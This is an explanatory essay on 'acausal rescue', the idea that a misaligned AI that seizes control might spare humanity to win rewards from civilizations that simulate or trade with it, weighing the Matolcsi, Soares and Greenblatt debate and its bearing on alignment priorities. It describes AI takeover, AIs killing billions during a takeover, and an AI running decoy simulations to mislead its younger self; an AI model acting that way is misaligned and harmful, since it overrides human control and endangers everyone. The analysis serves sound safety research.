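# Should hope of acausal rescue change AI alignment priorities?

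## What acausal rescue would be

Acausal rescue is a hypothetical way for humanity to survive after losing control of the world to an artificial intelligence. In this scenario, the AI could kill everyone and would gain a little by doing so, but it leaves people alive because it expects a reward from another civilization that built its own AI safely. That civilization is so far away, or in so separate a branch of reality, that neither side could ever send the other a message. Versions of the idea have circulated since at least 2007 among people who write about the dangers of advanced AI. The idea affects how bad a loss of control would be, and therefore how hard people should work now to prevent one.

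### Misaligned AI and trade without contact

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want, and alignment is the work of building AIs whose goals do not. Such an AI need not be malicious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. In a list of claims that Caplan (2016) answered, Yudkowsky noted that this machine would not hate people but would still have a use for their atoms. A takeover happens when a misaligned AI gains lasting control of the world against human wishes. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect a takeover to end in extinction. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) will have reason to kill everyone and will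 be able to, and so will do it. Those who hope for acausal rescue dispute the first step, that a superintelligence will have reason to kill everyone.

Acausal rescue would work through acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. The usual small-scale example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, one of the puzzles in *Decisions are not about changing the world*. Suppose identical twins sit in sealed rooms, each with one coin that she can keep or give up. If she gives it up, her sister receives three. The twins think so much alike that each can predict the other almost perfectly. Each ends up with one coin if both keep theirs, and three if both give. Neither can send a message or punish the other afterwards for keeping her coin, but a twin who thinks "she will do whatever I do" has a reason to give.

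Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes it as favoring the act with the best distribution over outcomes, holding fixed whatever lies outside your control. Your twin sister's choice lies outside your control, so you keep the coin. Evidential decision theory doesn't hold her choice fixed and judges an act by what it is evidence for. Giving is strong evidence that your sister gives too, so you give.

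Updateless decision theory goes further and has an agent follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. If a coin toss decides which twin has anything to give, and both twins see the result, the lucky twin loses a coin by giving and gets nothing back. Before the toss, however, a policy of giving was worth adopting, because it gave each twin an even chance of losing one coin and an even chance of receiving three. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses "ex ante" for a strategy that is best given the agent's uncertainty when choosing it and "ex post" for one that in fact leaves the agent better off. The updateless twin sticks to the ex ante policy and gives. A civilization that has already aligned its AI is in much the same position as the lucky twin, which is one reason this theory comes up so often in debates about rescue.

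### The simulation offer

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Dávid Matolcsi (2024) wrote the idea out as a concrete proposal because he could not find one in print. In his version, humanity or a similar civilization builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through a large part of the universe. It then uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI.

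The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just smart enough to take over its world and has not yet had time to build far more capable successors. If computer simulations were not good enough, Matolcsi suggests using physical planets under a fake sky. In many of these worlds, a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next.

The simulators want the AI to stabilize the world, make sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, and otherwise do the humans no harm. It should then rewrite its code so that it must never harm them and must let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as far as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out. It should do all this before it makes itself much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real. An AI that complies gets ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as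 it tortures no one. If it refuses, or begins by running tests, the simulators stop it and at best give it a server to run on.

Suppose an AI has taken over a real planet. It knows, partly from reading posts like Matolcsi's, that successful civilizations may be running such simulations, and it cannot tell whether it is in one. If it is a paperclip maximizer, sparing the humans loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is a simulation. If it assigns probability *p* to being in a simulation of this kind, it expects to gain 10*p* planets and lose 1 − *p*, so it should spare the humans whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. This calculation assumes that sparing the humans means giving up only one planet, which Matolcsi himself doubts.

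After the AI has bound itself, it can conquer the rest of the universe. As it does so, it will grow more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would build a fake universe on that scale. This confidence won't endanger people on Earth, because the AI will already have written the restriction into its own mind.

Matolcsi argues that the AI is probably in a simulation because, if each successful civilization runs many simulations, simulated takeovers outnumber real ones. He concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether counting makes sense in an infinite universe. People then use measure instead, which is the weight given to a possible world or branch when adding up outcomes across many of them. The clearest example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches (often called Everett branches, after the physicist Hugh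 Everett). Humanity might align its AI in some of those branches and fail in others. In this interpretation, physics determines the weights, and a branch with a measure of 0.01 counts for a tenth as much as one with 0.1. There is no agreed rule for weighting simulated worlds, so a thousand simulated Earths might or might not together outweigh a single physical one. Matolcsi's fallback of physical planets is partly an answer to this worry.

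### The same deal without simulations

Acausal rescue doesn't require simulations. A surviving civilization could instead work out what kinds of misaligned AI tend to arise, predict which of them would spare their makers as part of a trade, and turn some of its own planets into paperclips or whatever else those AIs want. The AI in the lost world predicts that a civilization elsewhere is making this trade. It never sees the paperclips, but it doesn't need to if it cares how many exist anywhere.

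Matolcsi thinks this is basically the same bargain, but that picturing simulations confuses people less. Both sides can gain because many humans value each additional planet less. A civilization with billions of planets would hardly miss ten, and it may care a great deal about a living Earth in some other branch. He prefers the language of trade only for reminding people that rescue means giving something up, since those ten planets could have held happy people instead of paperclips.

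The two versions require different reasoning from the AI. In the simulation version, even an AI that follows causal decision theory has a reason to comply, because if it is in a simulation, its good behavior causes the reward. In the pure trade version, an AI that knows its world is real must give something up for a reward that its act does not cause. It would have reason to do so only under evidential or updateless reasoning, or something close to them. One commenter under the post called the simulations "mostly a distraction" and the trade the real content. Matolcsi replied that nobody knows how the first AI to take over will reason, so it would be sensible to accommodate AIs less inclined toward acausal trade. Rewarding such an AI with ten planets in each of a million simulations takes about the same resources as rewarding it with ten million planets once, and gives it a far more obvious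 reason to suspect that it is in a simulation.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest mention that Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson to SL4, an internet discussion board. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and the posts around it, on a blog that appears to be Nelson's, give more detail. The blogger wanted to persuade a rogue AI over which he had no power that it might be living in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of his, who would reward kindness and punish cruelty. He admitted that no human would fall for this, but wondered whether an AI might.

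He also gave an example. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI, and a coin toss decides who builds. Alice would succeed, but Bob would mistakenly build a machine that cares only about keeping its reward button pressed. Nobody can tell beforehand which of them would fail. Alice announces in advance that if she wins, her friendly AI will create Bob's machine inside a simulation, show it exactly what it would have seen had Bob won, and shut off its reward unless it leaves the citizens reasonably free. Suppose the machine values ruling without regard for anyone at 1 and ruling while leaving people reasonably free at 0.999. Since it cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, it does better by leaving people free if it thinks there is more than a 0.001 chance that it is. The blog's author later noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, with a human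 villain, Dr. Evil, instead of an AI. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him, but was not entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

Nick Bostrom discussed the idea for a few pages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture." The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as a control method in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists it beside precautions such as isolating the AI from the outside world. Acausal rescue would have to work after such precautions had failed. *Message to Any Future AI* took up Nelson's idea in another form, telling the AI directly that it is probably inside a many-layered simulation that tests its benevolence toward humans.

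Soares argued against hopes of this kind in a 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. By Matolcsi's account, Soares held that humans with present-day technology could not build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence. He also held that nobody could get an AI to give up half the universe by offering it less than half in return, or by offering it part of what it had just given up. Threatening simulated AIs with torment would also fail, he argued, because a smart agent refuses to give in to threats.

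Matolcsi accepts nearly all of this criticism but says that his plan avoids the problems. Its simulators are the distant heirs of a civilization that won, so they have the technology to run the simulations and planets to trade. They ask the AI for one planet and offer ten in return. Unlike Nelson's proposal, the plan contains no punishment, and Matolcsi wants even an uncooperative AI to end up glad that the simulators created it. Soares's further objection is harder to answer. He sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans over anything else an AI might do. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a civilization like ours are the likeliest beings to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and that they would care about humans. That seems plausible for some of the simulators, but it leaves open how many others there are and what they would reward. Soares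 also doubts whether the winners would have enough resources to fulfill the offer.

### What a rescued world would look like

If the offer worked as Matolcsi hopes, people would go on living on Earth, raising children and running their own affairs, for a very long time. But they would live under a power that they did not choose and could not remove. It would decide which technologies were too dangerous for them and would own everything beyond Earth. Matolcsi sympathizes with the view that value grows with the resources put to good use, and on that view he calls this outcome "still a huge tragedy."

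This is the good case, and the rewards Matolcsi proposes allow for much worse ones. He would reduce the AI's ten planets in proportion to the number of people it killed during its takeover, but would still give it two if some human population remained permanently alive and free. He would also give two to an AI that killed everyone's body but kept their minds running in a virtual world, provided the copies were conscious as people are. An AI could earn ten more planets by improving life on Earth in ways that he would later approve of and that Earth's inhabitants did not much mind.

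These deductions would only give an AI in a hurry a reason not to kill people whose deaths gained it nothing. Being the first to seize the world is worth vastly more to it than a few planets, so the offer would give it no good reason to spare a large country if destroying it brought the AI closer to control.

Matolcsi hopes for more if an AI wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task, and so had little use for a universe. He would ask such an AI to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power to it, in return for guaranteed survival. Merely sparing the humans would give the AI a 50% chance of survival, and refusing to cooperate would give it at most 25%. If the AI accepted, people would also regain control of the wider future. Matolcsi admits that he does not know whether this would work, since the AI might prefer to keep the universe, simulate its own early life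 many times over, and let every copy succeed.

So the hope is for survival on one planet, after a takeover that may itself have killed a great many people. That hope raises the question of whether alignment work is worth less if failure might leave people alive. People could also become complacent on hearing of a possible rescue, even if the argument doesn't justify it. Matolcsi warns against this and says that people should go on trying to prevent a takeover in the normal way. He published his proposal, with a promise to help pay for it, partly so that a future AI would find it and take the offer seriously, but it is far from obvious that anything written today could have that effect.

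## How likely rescue is and what it would cost

### What the AI would give up

An AI would lose almost nothing by giving up the Earth, since it could take billions of other planets. It could lose much more by delaying its expansion into space. The fastest way to start spreading might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. An AI that spared people would have to build more slowly or set up its industry somewhere else, such as Mars. Meanwhile, the expansion of the universe would keep carrying distant galaxies permanently out of its reach.

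Matolcsi estimates the loss from this delay in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, using calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each year about three galaxies move out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of everything an AI could ever get to. Alien civilizations could increase the loss by claiming territory first. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would have reached Earth already. An expansion that runs for roughly 100 million years before it meets a rival loses about a hundred-millionth of its territory by starting a year late. He treats this as the most an AI could lose from a one-year delay. The figure is only an order of magnitude, since territory is a volume and a shortfall in every direction would roughly triple the loss, but the difference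 doesn't affect the argument. He also suspects that a sensible AI would want to spend some time making sure it could trust its successors before it launched probes that it might lose control of. In that case sparing people might hardly delay it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defended a version of rescue in the comments under Matolcsi's post. A year later, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he gave a similar estimate of the resources an AI would lose by keeping people alive. He thinks it would probably slow the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that this delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The two estimates are consistent, because a month's delay at Matolcsi's rate would lose a little under one billionth. Keeping people only as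 uploads, which are digital copies of their minds, might take a trillionth. An AI with only a faint reason to keep people alive might therefore choose an option that uses fewer resources than leaving the Earth alone, such as boiling the oceans and keeping the survivors in a shelter.

These figures assume a patient AI. An AI would lose more by waiting if it cared far more about this month than the next, or if it were racing other AIs to build up its industry. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since much of what they want would have lost its value by the time they won.

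Another commenter under Matolcsi's post thought that much of the AI's expected loss from sparing humanity would come from danger. People left alive for another year could build a second hostile AI, and if the first had not yet spread beyond Earth, it could lose everything to the second or to an asteroid. If sparing humanity raised the risk of losing everything by one in a million, that would be as bad for the AI as a hundred years of delay. Matolcsi replied that the AI he has in mind has already made sure that nobody can build a competitor, and that he didn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help it. That seems right for an AI that has firmly won, but the commenter's concern still applies to an AI that is fighting for control.

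### The price of a rescue

Whether surviving civilizations could cover these costs depends on how many of them there are. Take a large set of worlds like ours, all with equal resources, and let *p* be the share of them, by measure, in which people align their AI. In the remaining 1 − *p*, a misaligned AI takes over, and sparing the humans would cost it a fraction *c* of its resources. Altogether those AIs would give up *c*(1 − *p*). If each surviving civilization pays out a fraction *f* of its own resources, the AIs receive *pf* in total. They come out ahead only if *pf* is greater than *c*(1 − *p*), so each success must pay

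*f* > *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose that one world in ten succeeds and that sparing humanity causes a year's delay, so that *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 10⁻⁸. Each successful world must then give up more than 10⁻⁸ × 0.9/0.1 = 9 × 10⁻⁸ of its universe, or about one part in 11 million. If the universe were divided equally among the people now alive, as Matolcsi imagines, 80 people would own a hundred-millionth of it, and about 720 would own the share needed here.

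If only one world in a billion succeeds, *p* is 10⁻⁹. With the same *c*, the price is 10, so each surviving civilization would have to hand over ten times what it owned. Civilizations cannot pay once *p* falls below about *c*. The table gives approximate prices for a year's delay, for Greenblatt's billionth and for uploads.

| Share of worlds that succeed | *c* = 10⁻⁸ (a year's delay) | *c* = 10⁻⁹ | *c* = 10⁻¹² (uploads only) |
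|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in a billion | impossible | practically everything | 0.1% |

Running more simulations doesn't reduce the total reward needed. If each successful civilization runs *N* simulations and gives the AI a reward *r* in each, an AI's odds of being in a simulation rather than a real world are *pN* to 1 − *p*. Its expected gain is proportional to *pNr* and its expected loss to *c*(1 − *p*), so the total reward *Nr* must still exceed *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

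The variety of things that misaligned AIs might want doesn't raise the cost of rescue either. Soares objected that survivors would struggle to work out whether the AI that killed their counterparts had wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that survivors could simulate how such AIs arise and pay each kind in proportion to how often it wins. If obelisk builders make up 1 percent of victorious AIs and receive 1 percent of the payments, their costs and rewards shrink by the same factor.

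The formula assumes that an AI values resources in proportion to their amount. An AI whose only goal is survival might accept much less. The formula also assumes that the AI is sure it will receive what it is offered, and any doubt about this raises the amount needed.

### How rare successes might be

Soares based his main objection on the difference between *p* in the formula and the chance that humanity will succeed. Someone may give alignment a 20 percent chance because they don't know how hard the problem is. If a civilization like ours can solve it fairly easily, nearly every branch that splits off from now on will do so, but if it is far beyond us, nearly every branch will fail and need rescuing. Soares guessed that our outcome was "grossly overdetermined" in this way.

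He also worked out when survivors would be too rare to rescue anyone. Suppose that saving a doomed civilization would have taken just 75 quantum events, each with even odds, all going the right way. The branches in which this happens have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure, or about one part in 38 billion trillion. Survivors that rare could not secure a single star for the branches that failed, even if they gave up everything they had. This is the same formula with *c* set at one star. With *c* set at a year's delay, 27 such events are enough to put rescue out of reach, since 2⁻²⁷ is less than 10⁻⁸.

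Matolcsi took the number as a claim about humanity's odds. Soares explained that it was only the threshold for buying a star, though he guessed that survivors whom the dead would recognize as themselves would be even rarer. How rare they are depends on when their history split from ours. If it split fifty years ago, he thought 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save humanity, because small changes back then would have led to different people being born. If it split in 2024, his best guess was that they wouldn't be enough, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument. If it split when people could already hear self-replicating factories coming toward them, he saw almost no chance. Survivors from recent splits would be the most likely to care about us as versions of themselves, but there would be hardly any of them. Older splits would leave more survivors, but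 they would have far more lost populations to care about and less reason to choose ours.

Matolcsi found it hard to believe that the outcome was so fixed, even over five years. A nuclear strike on Taiwan could halt chip development, or El Salvador's president could hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalize the experiments, and either might affect whether anyone solves alignment. He and Greenblatt also argued that odds as low as Soares had in mind would undermine the case for working on alignment at all. Matolcsi also saw no reason to count only civilizations whose histories split from ours from now on. He thought any civilization would count, even one that split from ours 200 years ago, if it was similar enough to ours that his writing the proposal was evidence of someone there carrying it out.

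Matolcsi also suggested ways to keep an AI from concluding that successes are too rare to matter. Simulators could make their simulated humans even less prepared than we are, so that a real AI watching us make mistakes would suspect that more competent humans were simulating it. They could also make the simulated universe much smaller than their own, so that a tiny share of the real one would seem large by comparison. One commenter objected that this would only work on AIs with a poor grasp of decision theory. Matolcsi thought that it amounted to civilizations rescuing each other before they knew how competent they were, and the commenter accepted that this reasoning might hold.

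Matolcsi seems to have the stronger argument about 2⁻⁷⁵, at least for splits that are decades old, but that isn't enough to make rescue feasible. If about one branch in 10 billion survived, the surviving measure would be some 4 trillion times Soares's threshold, but the survivors still couldn't offer enough in trade for a year's delay. In the thread, Matolcsi admitted that trade gets difficult at one in a billion. For rescue to be feasible, the surviving fraction *p* has to be well above one in a hundred million, and neither side gave an argument that settles whether it is.

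Survivors with something to trade would also have competition. Soares imagined an AI in some other lost world offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in ours would turn its last planet into staples. If the other AI's branch had more measure than the surviving humans did, its offer could be better than theirs. Matolcsi replied that few bidders would want Earth in particular. Many people would give up ten distant planets for it, whereas an AI that values all planets equally gains nothing by giving up several to get one. This is a good answer about staple makers but a less convincing one about aliens, who might want Earth or its people for their own purposes.

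### The insurance pool

Greenblatt addressed the shortage of human survivors by including other civilizations in an insurance pool. The pool is a tacit agreement among civilizations, made before they know their fate, that those which succeed will use resources to save those which fail. A civilization that succeeds follows the same updateless reasoning as the lucky twin. It helps because, before it knew how things would turn out, it would have wanted to belong to a pool whose members helped.

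In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt gave an estimate he called conservative. He supposed that evolved life, as opposed to the AIs that overthrow it, ends up with 1 percent of the measure and devotes one millionth of its resources to saving other civilizations, either as insurance or out of ordinary kindness. That would put one hundred-millionth of everything toward rescue, which he said "gets you a lot."

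The payment achieves less if a year's delay costs 10⁻⁸, as much as Matolcsi allows. With *p* = 0.01, a payment of one millionth covers a cost *c* of up to 1.01 × 10⁻⁸. That barely covers the delay, so the AI would have almost no reason to prefer the deal to killing everyone. If the delay costs a billionth, the upper end of Greenblatt's later estimate, the same payment would cover it about ten times over.

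Soares was willing to assume the 1 percent but doubted that competent aliens would want us in their insurance pool. People don't pool their cancer risk, he wrote, with a man who has smoked all his life and has a tumor the size of a grapefruit in his throat. Smoking stands for a civilization's incompetence, and the tumor for the AI that is about to kill it. The man may plead that they would all have wanted to join before anyone had checked for tumors, but the others can reply that they don't smoke. He might still receive help, but only as charity.

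Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join the pool at ten, before his first cigarette. We don't yet know whether we are the smokers, and neither do many of the aliens. He compared the pool to a bet on the 20th digit of pi between people who haven't looked it up. An updateless agent would honor that bet even after losing. He also asked Soares to consider only the civilizations that looked to Soares about as competent as ours. If Soares thought a takeover about 85 percent likely, he should find it very unlikely that more than 99.9 percent of them would fail, even if alignment was hard and we were among the failures. If one in a thousand succeeded, a year's delay would take about a hundred-thousandth of each survivor's resources.

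Soares wasn't persuaded, because a civilization's survival, unlike a digit of pi, depends a lot on how well the civilization reasons. He thought the civilizations able to pay into the pool would be the ones that reasoned carefully enough to see that they didn't have to. They would find better things to insure against, such as a reckless faction of their own that might have launched an AI too early. He also wondered why they wouldn't just recreate some dead civilization themselves instead of paying the AI that killed it. And he saw a decent chance that failures across the pool would be "hypercorrelated." Aliens who looked as badly prepared as we do might all be facing a problem that none of them could solve, in which case adding more of them to the pool would bring in more claims and hardly any resources to pay them.

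Another commenter pointed out that aligned superintelligences would make this bargain on behalf of us and the aliens. There is no obvious reason why such a machine's reasoning should depend on how competent its makers were. This commenter gave about a 30 percent chance that humanity would survive to a substantial extent through some insurance trade, if nothing requiring fewer resources had already saved it. Greenblatt's "wild guess" was that insurance was 35 percent likely to matter given his view of the danger and 20 percent likely given Soares's, provided that kindness hadn't already secured most of what insurance could. He agreed with Soares that kindness was more likely than insurance to save anyone.

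The smoker comparison is most damaging if the survivors can see that they were never in much danger. A civilization that barely survived could less easily claim that its risk had been much lower than the lost world's. Charity would help people on a lost world as much as insurance would, but they could do nothing to qualify for it.

### What Soares conceded

One of Soares's objections did not last to the end of the debate. He had argued that distant survivors would struggle to tell the civilizations that really existed and fell from the far more numerous ones that merely might have. He compared the problem to gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It's easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but extremely hard to find the arrangements that would lead back to that corner if time ran in reverse. Each bit of remaining uncertainty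 would halve the resources the survivors could offer for any real world. Soares guessed that more than 50 bits would remain even after the survivors used the resources of whole stars on the problem, and he could easily imagine 1,000.

Matolcsi answered that a young AI in the real world has the same difficulty, since it can't tell what real worlds look like either. Suppose that evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches and that each civilization that succeeds runs two simulated takeovers. Then there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, and an AI that knows only this should put its chance of being in a simulation at 2/3. If it then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 meters per second squared and that its makers have two eyes, its estimate stays at 2/3, because as far as it can tell, these details are just as likely in a simulation as in reality.

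The two men agreed to bet $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges, and Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms. He conceded that the simulators might not need to guess, because they could look for life evolving naturally in their own part of the universe, wait until it was about to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI. He also conceded that simulators with a poor idea of which worlds were real could still make an offer worth accepting, provided their simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs' goals did not differ predictably from those of real ones. If all misaligned AIs accepted such offers, they would together control more than if they all refused. He called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect" and granted that the share of aliens who would act out of something like a contract was not vanishingly small.

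Soares did not concede that we should expect a rescue. If the simulators are really watching aliens in their own neighborhood, he argued, they have no need to hide. They could approach the AI, buy its makers for one star and give the makers a second star to live on. Soares therefore saw the scheme as an AI selling people, or recordings of their minds, to whatever aliens were nearby. Some buyers would be kind, but others would want us for reasons we might find bizarre, and he expected the future to be "weird rather than nice." Despite his concession, he still had doubts about how few humans would survive elsewhere and how many rivals would bid against them. Matolcsi still wanted artificial simulations as well, so that an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach would have some reason to keep its side of the bargain.

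### Why the AI might refuse

An AI may dismiss the simulation argument without weighing it, seeing no point in giving up a real planet for simulators it has never met. Matolcsi counts this among the more serious dangers to his plan. He guesses that an AI with so little patience for abstract argument would not manage a takeover, but he admits that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously. Greenblatt adds in the Redwood Research notes that even an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might not get around to it, just as human organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

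The opposite worry is that an AI open to such arguments would be open to all of them. One commenter under Matolcsi's post thought that others would quickly learn to exploit such an AI, and that it would never get as far as taking over. That objection would be fair if the offer were a trick, but a careful AI could accept a trade that leaves it with more of what it wants.

Soares thought the simulations would add nothing with one kind of AI and backfire with another. A paperclip maximizer that cares about the whole universe will try to maximize the total number of paperclips, regardless of how many copies of itself are in simulations. Another AI might care about its own experiences, added up over every copy. Simulators could pressure such an AI by creating many copies and making their future depend on obedience. The AI would have been better off if they had never made the offer, and they would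 have had no reason to make it to an AI sure to refuse. Soares therefore regarded the offer as a threat, which a sane AI would ignore. Matolcsi replied that he was trying to make a deal with paperclip maximizers and never threatened to destroy any paperclips. Greenblatt agreed that simulating an AI of the second kind could be a threat and set that case aside, though he thought some deal with it was probably possible.

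An AI that wins could also run its own simulations. Suppose humans had a small chance *p* of winning and would have run *s* simulations if they had. By running *sp*/*q* simulations in which nobody rewards kindness, the AI can convince its younger self that its chance of being in a human-run simulation is only about *q*. For example, if humans had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and would have run a million simulations, the AI needs only 100,000 to bring *q* down to 1 percent. The commenter who proposed this pointed out that the AI's simulations could be short and crude, since they'd only have to fool a young AI.

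Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs that cooperate. The AI would have trouble committing more resources than people who badly want to save the Earth. Extra simulations with no reward in them shouldn't matter to an AI that considers its total gains across all worlds, because they don't change how much it receives for sparing people. They could still mislead an AI that considers only which kind of world it is probably in, and Matolcsi included simulations to persuade that kind of AI.

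Some AIs may want things that no decent civilization would give them. Matolcsi thinks this obstacle is more likely than most of the others. Training on human data could leave an AI with strong preferences about what happens to people, and giving it ten planets might then let it commit an atrocity. He would try to negotiate something acceptable. For example, if an AI loved hunting real foxes, he would offer it 30 planets and robot foxes instead. If no compromise existed, the AI would have nothing to gain by sparing anyone.

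Greenblatt also saw a timing problem, because the AI gives up the most during the takeover and immediately after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilizations will do. If those civilizations know that the AI's early choices don't depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward those choices, and the AI can work this out too.

### Deaths during the takeover

Even an AI willing to trade with rich partners would have little reason to hold back while fighting for control. If releasing a deadly virus would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, it would lose 1 percent of everything it hoped to gain by holding back, which is a million times what it would lose from a year's delay. If one world in ten succeeded, each successful world would have to give up 9 percent of its resources to make restraint worthwhile. If fewer than about one in a hundred succeeded,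 even all their resources wouldn't be enough. Greenblatt therefore thought that a ten-millionth of a civilization's resources might be enough to change what an AI did after it had nearly complete control, but that changing its takeover plans would take much more.

The Redwood Research notes describe several ways in which people could die at this stage. An AI that was only just strong enough to win might need to kill more people to be sure of winning, and might keep killing afterwards to protect its hold on power. Failed attempts could also kill a great many people, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that at least one stood to gain from a pandemic. But an AI might also avoid killing people because it needed human allies for a while.

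A commenter on Soares's earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?* wrote that there was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Matolcsi quotes nearly the same estimate from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and accepts it as a summary of his own conclusion, though he thinks an AI would probably do well to accept his offer.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

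Greenblatt's notes, published in September 2025, contain the most detailed estimate. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will or changes them into someone else entirely.

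He begins with industry, because an AI with full power and no reason to spare people would kill them all as a side effect of building. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a slight reason to spare them, and about 20 percent likely that a slight reason wouldn't be enough. The chance that the AI has such a reason and that it is enough is therefore roughly 70 percent. After allowing for AIs with stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 15 percent chance that industry causes extinction. The AI might also actively want to kill people, which adds about 4 percentage points. If industry hasn't already killed everyone, the takeover itself has a 5 percent chance of doing so and kills a quarter of people on average. The total chance of extinction is 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases about 35 percent of people die, so the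 expected death toll is roughly half of all people.

Very little of this is an estimate of acausal rescue. Greenblatt's 85 percent also covers AIs that care slightly about people for their own sake and AIs that expect to meet aliens who would trade for people's survival. He gives no separate number for trade with civilizations the AI will never meet. His estimate could stay about the same even if acausal trade were impossible, as long as one of the other motives was common enough.

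The following year, *John Clark Levin's Shortform* praised Greenblatt's work and discussed these notes. An estimate that appears to be Levin's puts expected deaths at around 89 percent if there is a takeover, on the grounds that many misaligned AIs would not calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies. For instance, an AI might run a physics experiment whose result overturned its picture of the world and made it determined to kill everyone, even at great risk and harm to itself. Offering such an AI enough to make up for a year's delay would not stop it.

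A reader who commented on the Redwood Research notes estimated acausal rescue separately. The reader gave a 1 percent chance to training leaving an AI that cared about people in a way that kept them alive, and another 1 percent to trade with branches in which humanity had solved alignment. The reader put the second figure so low for the same reason Soares gave, which is that if we lose, we were probably always going to lose, and the few branches that survived would have very little to bargain with. The reader gave 5 to 10 percent to aliens, which covered both acausal trade and an AI keeping people alive to sell to aliens it might meet later. The reader thought this would require a fair number of aliens to be sad that humans in particular no longer existed, in a way that a trillion happy beings somewhere else could not make up for.

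## Whether rescue lowers the value of alignment work

People who have put numbers on acausal rescue give it anything from a 1 percent chance to about 35 percent, depending on who they expect to pay for it. If the higher figures are right, losing control of AI would be less disastrous than it looks, and people could perhaps afford to work a little less hard on alignment. That conclusion rests on four premises:

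1. If a misaligned AI takes over, there is a fair chance that it will spare people because it expects distant civilizations to reward it.
2. A world in which it spares them is nearly as good as one with an aligned AI.
3. The chance of being spared is the same however hard people work on alignment.
4. Some other use of the same effort would do almost as much good.

Matolcsi rejects the conclusion, although he is the main defender of rescue. Greenblatt accepts a mild version of it for people with certain values.

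### A simple model

The following model does not come from the debate, but it shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance that humanity aligns its AI, as someone deciding what to work on would estimate it. (In the price formula, *p* was the share of worlds that succeed, which can be a very different number.) Let *r* be the chance of rescue if humanity fails, and let *s* be the value of a rescued world when an aligned world counts as 1 and extinction as 0. The expected value of the future is then

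*p* + (1 − *p*)*rs*.

This leaves out the payment that a successful civilization would make to the AIs, which is tiny unless successes are very rare.

Alignment work raises *p*. With no hope of rescue, each success replaces a world worth nothing. If rescue is possible, each success replaces a world worth *rs* on average, so for fixed *r* and *s*, the work is worth 1 − *rs* times as much as it would be without rescue.

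On a survival-focused view, most of the value at stake lies in the lives of existing people and Earth's survival. Someone with this view might set *s* at 0.8, subtracting a fifth for deaths during the takeover and for living under an AI that nobody chose. If *r* is 0.3, alignment work keeps 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 of its value. A project that raises the chance of success from 10 to 11 percent would then add 0.0076 instead of 0.01.

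That is close to the largest discount that any published estimate of *r* would support. The reader who gave a 1 percent chance to rescue by other human branches should take off less than 1 percent. The discount also shrinks if a rescued world is worth less than 0.8. If loss of control and the deaths Greenblatt expects bring *s* down to 0.5, the work keeps 0.85 of its value.

On a resource-focused view, value grows roughly in proportion to the cosmic resources put to good use. Here *s* might be 10⁻⁸, and with *r* at 0.3, alignment work keeps 0.999999997 of its value. Even this *s* is generous, since 10⁻⁸ of the reachable universe is about 150 galaxies by Ord's figures, and Matolcsi asks the AI for one planet.

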